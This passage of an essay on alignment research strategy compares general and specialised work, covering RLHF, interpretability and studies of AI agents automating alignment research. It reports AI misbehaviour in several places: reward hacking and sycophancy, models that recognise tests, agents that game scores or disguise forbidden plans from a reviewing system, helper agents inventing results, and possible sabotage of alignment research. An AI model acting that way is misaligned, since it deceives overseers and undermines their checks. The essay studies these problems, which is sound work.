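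That is close to what Wentworth predicts. People had spent years making and testing improvements to the formula, and all of them could then be deleted at once without any player noticing. But the search survived, and so did fishtest, which the developers had used to tune the old formula and now used to measure the network.

A small test suggests that later improvements to the rest of the program did not depend on the network. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a user reports running Stockfish 16, the last release that still contained the formula, with its network switched off. It was about 30–40 points stronger in fast games than the last version before the network. The formula had not changed between the two versions, so the gain presumably came from better search. This is one hobbyist's result, but it fits Greenblatt's view that good components stay useful when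 the components around them change.

Stockfish's search could survive because it needs only a score for each position, however the program calculates it. The network was also designed so that only part of it has to be recalculated after a typical move, which lets an ordinary processor run it fast enough for a search that examines a very large number of positions. Programs such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use larger networks with a different kind of search. If the Stockfish developers had chosen that approach, they might have had to abandon their search as well.

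This is a problem for Wentworth's second premise, that whoever solves the bottleneck can accept spoiling existing solutions to everything else. Stockfish already had an excellent search, so its developers had good reason to prefer an evaluation that worked with it. In the parable, this would be like taking whichever of two equally fast roads the Clever One had already found petrol on. The premise holds when the bottleneck has only one workable solution or when the rest of the work would be easy to replace, but neither was true in chess.

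The old formula also helped train the network. The network learned to match evaluations of millions of positions, which at first came from moderate-depth searches by Stockfish using the old formula. This use didn't last either. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers of Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, trained its network on billions of positions from the Leela Chess Zero team.

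Wentworth's word "worthless" also doesn't suit a formula that had made Stockfish stronger for about a decade. An improvement can be valuable without lasting, as javanotmocha's critic said of HIV treatment. The same is true of a method that keeps today's AI systems from giving dangerous advice. Wentworth can reply that temporary improvements don't help with the problem he is worried about, because once very capable systems exist, a failure may be too serious for anyone to replace the method and try again.

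### Learning from human feedback

Some alignment methods have stayed in use longer than the AI systems they were designed for, and the clearest example is learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on simulated robots and video games. A person watched two short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the system then learned to score well with the reward model. After about 900 choices, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in code.

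The systems developers align today have little in common with that robot, but the method carried over to them. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same three steps to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. People preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Developers still train models on human judgements, but they have changed much of the procedure. In some versions, AI systems make many of the choices between answers. In others, the developer trains the model directly on the choices, without a reward model. For mathematics and programming, automatic checks often replace both the choices and the reward model.

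The surviving idea is to learn a goal from comparisons when nobody can write the goal down. It depended very little on the kind of system being trained, so it might have passed Wentworth's test of generality in 2017, when few people expected language models to become so important. The details that suited robots and video games were easier to replace.

The method's main weakness also carried over. A system trained on human judgments can learn to win approval without doing what its judges want. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, partly because of training on users' approval.

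The method has been a great success by the critic's measure of generality, because later researchers have used it constantly, but nobody can say yet whether it succeeds by Wentworth's. It has kept working across new generations of models, but all of them are neural networks that people can still supervise to some extent, so it has not yet been tested by the kind of paradigm shift he expects.

Some safety methods may not survive even the next generation of models. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

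### Understanding networks or only testing them

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have had to decide which earlier methods to keep. One difficulty is that a network represents far more concepts than it has units, so a single unit may respond to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate these concepts by rewriting the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a feeling.

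By early 2025 several groups had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intentions in users' requests. The team compared classifiers built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary *probes*, very simple classifiers that learn directly from the network's activity. The autoencoder classifiers did worse on kinds of request that were missing from their training data, and training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give this research lower priority but keep the autoencoders as one tool among others. They had been useful, for example, for noticing faults in a dataset.

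In this case earlier work lost value because a method that needed fewer resources worked better on the task the team cared about, although nobody had solved a central problem. Wentworth's argument doesn't cover this kind of loss, which could happen to general work as easily as to specialised work. Steinhardt's advice to test the riskiest part first would suggest comparing the two methods early. Somebody could have done so before the field put so much work into autoencoders, because the probes had been available all along.

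Nanda has become more pessimistic about the larger project. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. In the interview, Nanda describes probes as a simple, boring technique that works, and recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe.

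Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach in late 2025. Its researchers would work directly on problems that matter for making very capable AI go well, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They would measure their progress on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on today's models. They would start with the simplest methods, such as probes or reading a model's reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those failed. The team still allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and checking the result on a proxy task.

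Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers were dealing with a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when somebody was testing it. Simple steering, in which researchers push the network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, worked better than more complex methods.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious approach soon afterwards. He thought that claims of its failure were exaggerated, and pointed to progress in finding small, understandable circuits inside networks, including networks that his group had trained with most of their connections removed. He gave two reasons for wanting full understanding. The first is that behaviour alone may not distinguish a trustworthy AI system from one that is only pretending to be trustworthy. The second is that future systems will probably be very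 different from present ones, and the better researchers understand why a method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least the more likely they are to have some warning before it fails.

Gao's second reason is close to Wentworth's case for generality. It also fits Soares's survey, in which he counted only the most ambitious research on networks as a possible attempt on the hard part of alignment. But Gao's examples come from networks much smaller than the leading models, so his own results also have to carry over to larger ones. People who understand a circuit in a small network with few connections may learn little from it about a large network trained in the usual way.

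Nanda's team has a different reason to expect its work to last. A probe trained on one model is usually no use on the next, because the two networks store their concepts differently. But researchers can quickly train a new probe with the same technique, so they lose very little when the model changes. Stockfish's developers similarly replace the network in almost every release and keep the tools for training it. Retraining a probe works only if the researchers have reliable examples. They can collect requests that are clearly harmful, but they can't easily collect cases in which they know a very capable system is deceiving them.

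*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later criticism of the team's approach, describes pure research on networks as a slow bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can predict. It acknowledges that this bet is hard to justify when people think they have little time, but calls the pragmatic alternative "quietly broken". A proxy task can mislead, since a method that detects harmful requests well may still fail to detect a deceptive system.

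The evidence so far does not settle this disagreement. The test that counted against sparse autoencoders measured how useful they are on current models, where Gao would not expect the main benefit of deeper understanding to appear. The progress he cites shows that researchers can explain more of what happens inside some networks, but it does not yet show that these explanations will help with a much more capable one.

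## What changes when AI systems do much of the research?

Every argument so far depends on researchers' time being scarce. Javanotmocha's case for general results started from how few people work on alignment, and Wentworth's argument about small gains assumes that an hour spent on one problem can't be spent on another. AI systems can now do some research for a few dollars an hour, which could change both arguments.

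### How many people work on alignment

An estimate from September 2025 lists 68 active organisations doing technical AI safety research, with the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff, roughly twice the compiler's figure for 2022. Another 489 or so people work on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler found the organisations with the help of an AI tool and estimated the size of each from its website. Critics pointed out that the estimate leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do similar work under another name. Someone who works at a centre listed as having 10 people said it had about 18.

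The numbers for AI companies are even less certain. The same estimate puts 85 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026) counted roughly 373 full-time staff focused on making AI safe, out of more than 11,000 at those three companies and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the earlier estimate had 15 technical researchers. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many people in six months, so the two counts presumably include different kinds of job.

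The post *PSA*, from June 2026, claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence. It names as exceptions one small research centre, a newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered academics and independent researchers. According to the post, most other people in AI safety do work such as measuring what systems can do, assessing risks or studying how misalignment arises. One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at "a few hundred". Its writer counted research on supervising AI systems and on the inner workings of networks, because they expect many of that research's lessons to remain important as systems become more powerful.

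The two sides largely agree about what researchers are doing. They disagree, as Greenblatt and Wentworth do, about whether that work will carry over to superintelligence. Counting alignment researchers therefore does little to settle the dispute, because whom to count depends on which side one takes.

Many more people are trying to enter AI safety. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000–2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year, more than three times the 620 in the earlier estimate. It found a shortage of experienced researchers who can supervise them. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who can work independently, and the review suggests that progress in AI will further reduce the need for junior staff.

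Even without the newcomers, the field could buy a lot of extra working time. The agents in one recent study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers they used to train other models. At that price, 150 agents running day and night would cost roughly $100,000 a week and work about as many hours as 620 people on a 40-hour week. How much this helps depends on what an agent can do in an hour.

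### Ten failures with a score

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley tested whether agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

All ten are plausible in AI systems people use today. A model may agree with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), say something it knows to be false, make claims that its source doesn't support, or sound confident when it doesn't know the answer. It may comply with a disguised harmful request, obey instructions hidden in a document, reveal private information, or let somebody's demographic group influence what it writes. It may also exploit a loophole instead of doing what the user wants, or take harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage it doesn't need.

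For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code and rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used material from the tests. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results and code, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

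The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on a test has closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. If a method closes 80%, 40% and 0% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero because it multiplies the results. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

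The agents improved the scores for all ten failures, and for each one the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. Having several tests mattered, because agents that tried to improve the score on only one didn't find a method that generalised.

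Chen and colleagues are more cautious about results across different failures, since correcting one can make another worse. In their experiments on larger models, they therefore had the agents address all ten together. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers did not test whether such improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

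The fixes therefore also worked on new tests and larger models, but all these models belong to the current paradigm. Wentworth could accept every result and still expect the methods to fail after a paradigm shift.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the team then implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

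The study doesn't present this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see a score and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was probably partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The highest of four human ideas would be only about three points too high. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have produced better ideas.

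The experiment also tested whether people could help by choosing the direction. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that started from whatever the agents preferred. For problems like these, people apparently don't need to choose the method, although in this study they had already chosen the failures and the tests.

The agents did not explore widely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. On power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of training methods. If agents searched this narrowly in the example with twenty routes, hundreds of them might cover only one or two. The narrow search did no obvious harm here, since scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed about the same. Requiring more novel methods produced a model that, in simulated conversations, was much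 safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

### Two questions without a score

The same model did badly on a less clearly defined task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. An agent had six days to write its own paper on each question, with $3,000 for running Claude Opus 4.8 and a separate budget for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' work.

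One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from a fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

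The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when they had to decide what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, most of them after small or artificial tests. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

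The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither abandoned its approach and started again, though both had the time and money to do so.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw much the same failures. The evidence is still thin, because the study had only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results. They couldn't use Anthropic's strongest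 model, and they plan to test newer ones, so the findings may soon be out of date.

### Choosing and checking

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the model can't explain why the agents succeeded in one and failed in the other. The most likely explanation is that the agents in the first study got a reliable score after every attempt and could try again within an hour or so. This is an inference, since the studies also differed in other ways. For example, it is harder to write a paper good enough for a leading conference than to improve on an untrained model.

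If the inference is right, cheap AI labour helps most with small, well-defined problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. That would suit fields made of separable components, as Greenblatt describes them. People would still have the slower work of choosing the problems and checking whatever a score can't measure.

Amdahl's law limits how much a project speeds up when agents accelerate only part of it. Suppose a project takes ten months, seven for building and running experiments and three for choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents do the first part 100 times as fast, the whole project is only about 3.3 times as fast. It still takes about 3.1 months, nearly all of it spent on choosing and checking.

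Poor checking would also limit what the field gains from more results. Suppose 10 of every 100 results are sound, and reviewers accept nine of them along with 18 of the 90 unsound ones. Two-thirds of the accepted results are then wrong. If agents produce ten times as many results of the same quality, the field gets ten times as many sound results but still can't tell them from the unsound ones it has accepted. If a better test still accepted nine of the ten sound results but only 1% of the unsound ones, about 91% of the accepted results would be sound. In this example, the better test would help the field far more than additional agents.

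Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. They also warn that agents have no target to optimise for when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days, so testing each attempted fix would take much longer. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

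Some evidence suggests that checking may not remain a human job. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers were better at judging the two papers than the agents were at writing them. If such reviewers are reliable, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents, and progress might be quick. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' own reviewer was also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright.

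A commenter on earlier proposals to automate alignment research suggested starting with the bottleneck instead of the technology. A thermometer, for example, automates the part of a scientist's work that people once did by judging heat by touch, but most of its value comes from the discovery that a single number can predict how hot and cold things will affect each other. The commenter thought that people should first understand a research bottleneck this well, and that automating it should then be straightforward. If so, people would have to do the hardest part before agents could help much.

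Cheap AI labour affects Wentworth's advice in two opposite ways. It makes specialised work easier to justify, because a result with only a 5% chance of being useful may be worth a few hundred dollars. In the example with twenty routes, agents could cover every route if somebody assigned them to different ones. But it also strengthens the case for leaving small problems, like the friends' petrol, until later. If agents will soon be able to solve a subproblem in two days, a researcher who spends this year on it may save the field only those two days.

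This doesn't apply to research that people need before they can trust the agents. As *PSA* points out, many researchers try to align the current and next generations of AI systems so that those systems can help align later ones. Researchers can't leave this work to trustworthy agents, because such agents may not exist without it.

### Which alignment research people can evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has considered AI systems that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building them is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence directly. If people could align a superintelligence themselves, they could also build these systems and use their help to do it. Even if people could never do it alone, they might be able to build AI systems that could.

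Automating research safely depends partly on being able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work. The easiest to evaluate is work with a number that goes up when it succeeds, like the scores in the study of ten failures. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but people have a fairly good record of judging it through experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest, because often people can only test it by thinking about it, and alignment researchers already disagree about which conceptual work is good.

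He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. He would then use the automated researchers to improve ways of supervising AI systems, detecting deception and seeing what happens inside networks. These improvements are meant to make the conceptual part of alignment research easier to check, so that people could try to automate it too.

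The study by Kirgis and colleagues shows that the agents' poor research ability is an obstacle, as well as evaluation. Its two questions came from empirical science, and the reviewers easily recognised that the agents' answers were poor. That failure is less dangerous than convincing but mistaken work, because people can see it and wait for better agents. But the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the field couldn't provide such reviewers for thousands of papers.

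Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because physicists at a good university wrote it. People use both kinds of evidence to judge human research. For instance, they usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer and not just to please them. They may have much less reason to think this about an AI system, and would then have to check its work more carefully.

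Carlsmith expects some help from the rest of the economy, because companies that want AI systems to do valuable work in other fields will also need ways to evaluate that work and will invest in finding them. But that help could come too late if AI systems accelerate capabilities research first. He also takes seriously the possibility that capable systems will deliberately sabotage alignment research or hold back their best work. Even if automated researchers are good, people might not give them enough time or computing power.

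### The dispute over handing research to AI

Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about whether people could eventually hand over the whole problem to AI systems. Carlsmith calls it a hand-off when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Research could be automated without a hand-off if people let AI systems run it and step in when they see something wrong.

Wentworth calls handing all of superintelligence alignment to early AI systems "a recipe for slop", meaning work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. An AI assistant could produce alignment research that satisfies its users but fails after the next paradigm shift. He argues that to notice this in time, people must understand for themselves how results generalise beyond the current paradigm.

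Greenblatt answers that people might be able to hand over the work without judging the research directly, if other evidence about an AI system's judgement and honesty was good enough. The system might also reduce the danger in some way other than alignment research.

In Carlsmith's terms, Wentworth wants people to be able to judge the work itself, while Greenblatt thinks that judging the process that produced it might be enough. Suppose an AI system makes no serious errors in 300 tasks that people can check. If later tasks are similar, people can be 95% confident that its rate of serious error is below 1%. But the tasks they want to hand over are the ones they can't check, and the system could behave differently on those, either because the tasks are harder or because it detects that nobody can catch its mistakes.

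The two studies give a little evidence of how far people can trust the process today. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. In five cases an assisting agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent noticed each time. These results are encouraging, but they come from settings where people could check what had happened.

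Greenblatt asked whether handing over the work to aliens or another group of humans, instead of AI systems, would also be fatal without a full solution to alignment. Wentworth said it would be for aliens, and that for humans it would depend on the details. In his view, a safe hand-over requires people to recognise slop and to keep the AI's more powerful successors aligned. He sees this as the core of aligning superintelligence, so anyone ready to hand over the work safely would already have finished the hard part.

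People delegate work they can't fully check, as patients do with surgeons. But patients benefit from a long record of operations whose results other people could see, and surgeons don't design more powerful successors to themselves. The comparison therefore supports Greenblatt's argument more on the problem of slop than on that of successors.

Greenblatt's estimate that current methods could reduce the risk of a hand-over to perhaps 25% is only a judgement. Wentworth couldn't think of any current alignment technique that would plausibly work on an AI system far beyond human ability. He asked whether Greenblatt really imagined that computers the size of planets would run neural networks and reason in human language.

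Greenblatt agreed that computers of that kind would very probably use something entirely different, but he was thinking of the first systems far more capable than people. He thinks developers might build those by scaling up present methods. He would also accept developers deliberately keeping those methods so that current safety tools still applied, even if another approach was more competitive.

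Wentworth granted that somebody could try this by refusing every opportunity to change paradigm. He thought it very unlikely to happen, and wasn't sure it would work even in principle, because present methods might never reach that level or might become too expensive on the way. The value of today's specialised alignment research therefore depends partly on whether AI developers would give up a more powerful technology to keep using the one they know how to make safe.

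## What does each strategy cost researchers and their field?

An alignment researcher who works on the bottleneck may go years without results. One who looks for a general result may never find it, and one who specialises may do good work that nobody ends up needing. Funders also take a risk, because they pay for research they can't easily judge. When a respected group fails, others may give up on the whole problem.

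### Years without results

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Nate Soares works, has written frankly about its failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to develop smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. MIRI says in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and that it turned to alignment in about 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme with more engineering. Its leaders wanted to find a way to build AI that would be easier to align than neural networks trained in the usual way.

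At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress, though concrete results had been disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

Soares didn't know whether his team had carried out the programme badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. If the execution was at fault, another team might succeed with a similar programme, but a flaw in the theory would be a reason not to try. Outsiders could hardly work out which it was, because MIRI kept most of this research secret for fear of speeding up dangerous AI. The field therefore learned much less from the failure than it might have.

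The deadline also affected the decision. Soares thought that if work was going too slowly, MIRI would do better to drop it and look for something with a real chance of succeeding in time. They gave up the programme without having shown that it couldn't work, although he and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory.

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024), a total of between $29 million and $36 million, though only part of this paid for the failed programme. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and by the end of 2024 it had concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It didn't know whether the funders of its research would also pay for the policy and communication work. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported media appearances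 and six new papers on technical AI governance.

One member of staff disagreed that the failure justified such a large change. She recorded her dissent in the strategy update, arguing that MIRI's advantage over other groups in the medium to long term lay in research. A commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own line of attack on alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions. The commenter pointed out that physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. If alignment researchers share a comparable mistake, they may all have misidentified the bottleneck, and most of their work on it could be lost. Early tests that take little work, like Steinhardt's, would limit that loss only if they happened to test the shared assumption.

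Another commenter, who had received support from MIRI, thought that its admission of defeat had persuaded many people that any similar approach was doomed. If so, the failure of one programme may have discouraged researchers from trying similar approaches that MIRI never attempted.

A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked which of the institute's projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee, speaking personally, replied that the ambitious research push had been absolutely the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. (The employee dated the push to 2020–2021, but presumably meant the programme begun in 2017.) They considered the earlier work on agent foundations a clear success, because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency. That influence would count as success on the measure javanotmocha's critic prefers, but it doesn't show that any of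 the ideas will be part of a solution.

The employee added that MIRI's estimates of its own chances of success had been fairly accurate, and that smaller, clearer projects had succeeded more often than larger, vaguer ones. Since a good bet can still fail, a donor could check whether this one was good only by comparing a list of MIRI's past estimates with the results, and the employee didn't supply such a list.

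In any long project on a bottleneck, funders have difficulty judging whether an approach is sound before it produces results. Suppose a funder believes that one in five teams has a sound approach, that a sound approach has only a 20% chance of producing results within three years, and that an unsound one never produces any. If a team has no results after three years, the chance that its approach is sound falls only from 20% to about 17%. If sound approaches had a 90% chance of producing results in that time, it would fall to about 2%. The funder therefore learns much less from three years without results when the problem is hard.

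In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, who spent about ten years on those problems, writes that people who work on them should expect less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. He recommends keeping a way out and, if it helps, doing some more conventional work alongside. He also thinks people who don't want to accept these disadvantages should admit it, because otherwise they may take a job on a neighbouring problem and convince themselves that they are working on the hard part.

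### General results that are out of reach or hard to use

In the twenty-route example, the general result is worth 2, a specialised result is worth 0.5 on average, and a researcher who looks for the general result is certain to find it. If she instead has only a 20% chance of finding it, the search is worth 0.4 on average, so specialising is the better choice. Her chance must be above 25% for the search to be better, and higher still if the search takes longer than specialised work.

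One commenter thinks excessive generality is a main reason people fail to make progress, and wants them to specialise instead and admit that their work might turn out to be useless. Nobody in the discussion gave figures on how often researchers fail for this reason.

A general result may also be too abstract to use. It can be compatible with every possible solution because it rules nothing out. One critic of Wentworth's research on natural abstraction accepted that his mathematical framework could be correct, but said that somebody would still have to connect it to real systems and use it to predict correctly how advanced AI will behave. The critic thought it very unlikely that such systems would rely on natural abstractions enough for people to find a system's goal and replace it. Another commenter was more hopeful, and cited an experiment suggesting that different networks represent information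 in similar ways even when the data are unlike anything in their training. That is some evidence that shared concepts exist, but it doesn't yet give developers a way to align a system.

Even a general result that eventually proves essential may arrive too late, or do no good because nobody finishes the rest of the solution in time. In a comment on the same essay, tsvibt compares alignment to getting to the moon with the technology of Ancient Greece. In this comparison, most work on agent foundations would be like mathematicians following their curiosity, which leads over the centuries to calculus, a very useful tool for planning the flight. The comparison is only an illustration, but Wentworth's measure of generality does leave out this cost of delay.

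Wentworth's advice may also discourage beginners. The commenter who suggested practising on hotels in random cities worried that telling people to do only the most important work paralyses them, when they need to do something, however unimportant, to start improving. The commenter expected Wentworth to answer that practice is fine as part of a plan to learn a general skill. But beginners may not know how to make such a plan, and practising is one way to learn how.

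Wentworth has said that people can practise by picking some interesting problems, preferably not about AI, and working on them for a while, so he and the commenter may not disagree much. His test of generality applies to contributions, and a practice project can be worth a beginner's time even if its result is useless to everyone else. But beginners may hear only the advice about contributions and never start. Nobody has counted how many people this has happened to, or how many have gone on practising for years without moving to anything that matters.

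### Alice, Bob and visible progress

A specialist may learn after years of work that her results are irrelevant. Javanotmocha's critic admitted that this would feel so bad that they would undervalue specialised work, but thought researchers should judge a project by what it was worth when they chose it. Wentworth worries more about specialists who never learn that their work is irrelevant.

In a December 2024 essay, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compared most people in AI safety to a drunk man who has lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He calls this *streetlighting*, and his main explanation for it is a story about two new researchers, Alice and Bob. (This Alice has nothing to do with the one who plans the drive.)

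Alice spends a few months on how to find out what an AI system knows, the problem that Christiano's reporter was meant to solve. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same few months on training by debate. He gets small but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks that Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck. But funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, and can hardly measure whether it makes humanity safer.

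This process can change a field quickly, even if nobody decides that the easier problems matter more. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 70% of those on hard problems stop, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, one or two people still work on the hard problems and about 26 on the easy ones, so roughly 95% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

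Wentworth doesn't think this explains everything, because many newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder has judged them. He describes Carol, who is working on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds she sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as that the easier work will make useful marginal progress.

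His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the abilities of a new physics PhD, mainly because they know many mathematical tools and can often see where one might apply. He would also have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. A physics doctoral student who wanted to help replied that their only lead was to apply to a well-known training programme, which they feared would steer them towards problems chosen for being easy.

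Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and says the essay won't argue for it. He also acknowledges that Alice and Bob's story would be just as possible if the easy problems were the right ones. The story can therefore explain how researchers might end up working on the wrong problems, but it doesn't show that they have. One critic thought Wentworth was far too confident about both Alice's problem and Bob's. The critic said the known objections show that these approaches could fail in the worst case, but don't rule out a messy combination of methods that works well enough.

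Another commenter compared alignment with the history of language models. For years many experts dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching unrelated to real understanding, and some papers that now look crucial attracted little notice when they appeared. Work that seems to avoid the hard problem can therefore turn out to solve it. Wentworth accepted this to some extent. He said that if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have, research on the inner workings of networks would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems of alignment. But he thought people could often see that a piece of work was not on that track, and generality was one of his tests for this.

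### Solving problems that developers already recognise

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks some specialised work may do harm even when it succeeds. The idea came to him in November 2025, while he was trying to work out why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow the release of an AI system until it is solved. One example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. An *illegible* problem is obscure or hard to understand, so leaders may release the system anyway. Researchers who solve the legible problems remove the leaders' reasons to wait, which leaves less time for the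 illegible ones. Wei Dai therefore thinks work on very legible problems has low or even negative value, and that getting leaders to recognise an illegible problem is almost as good as solving it.

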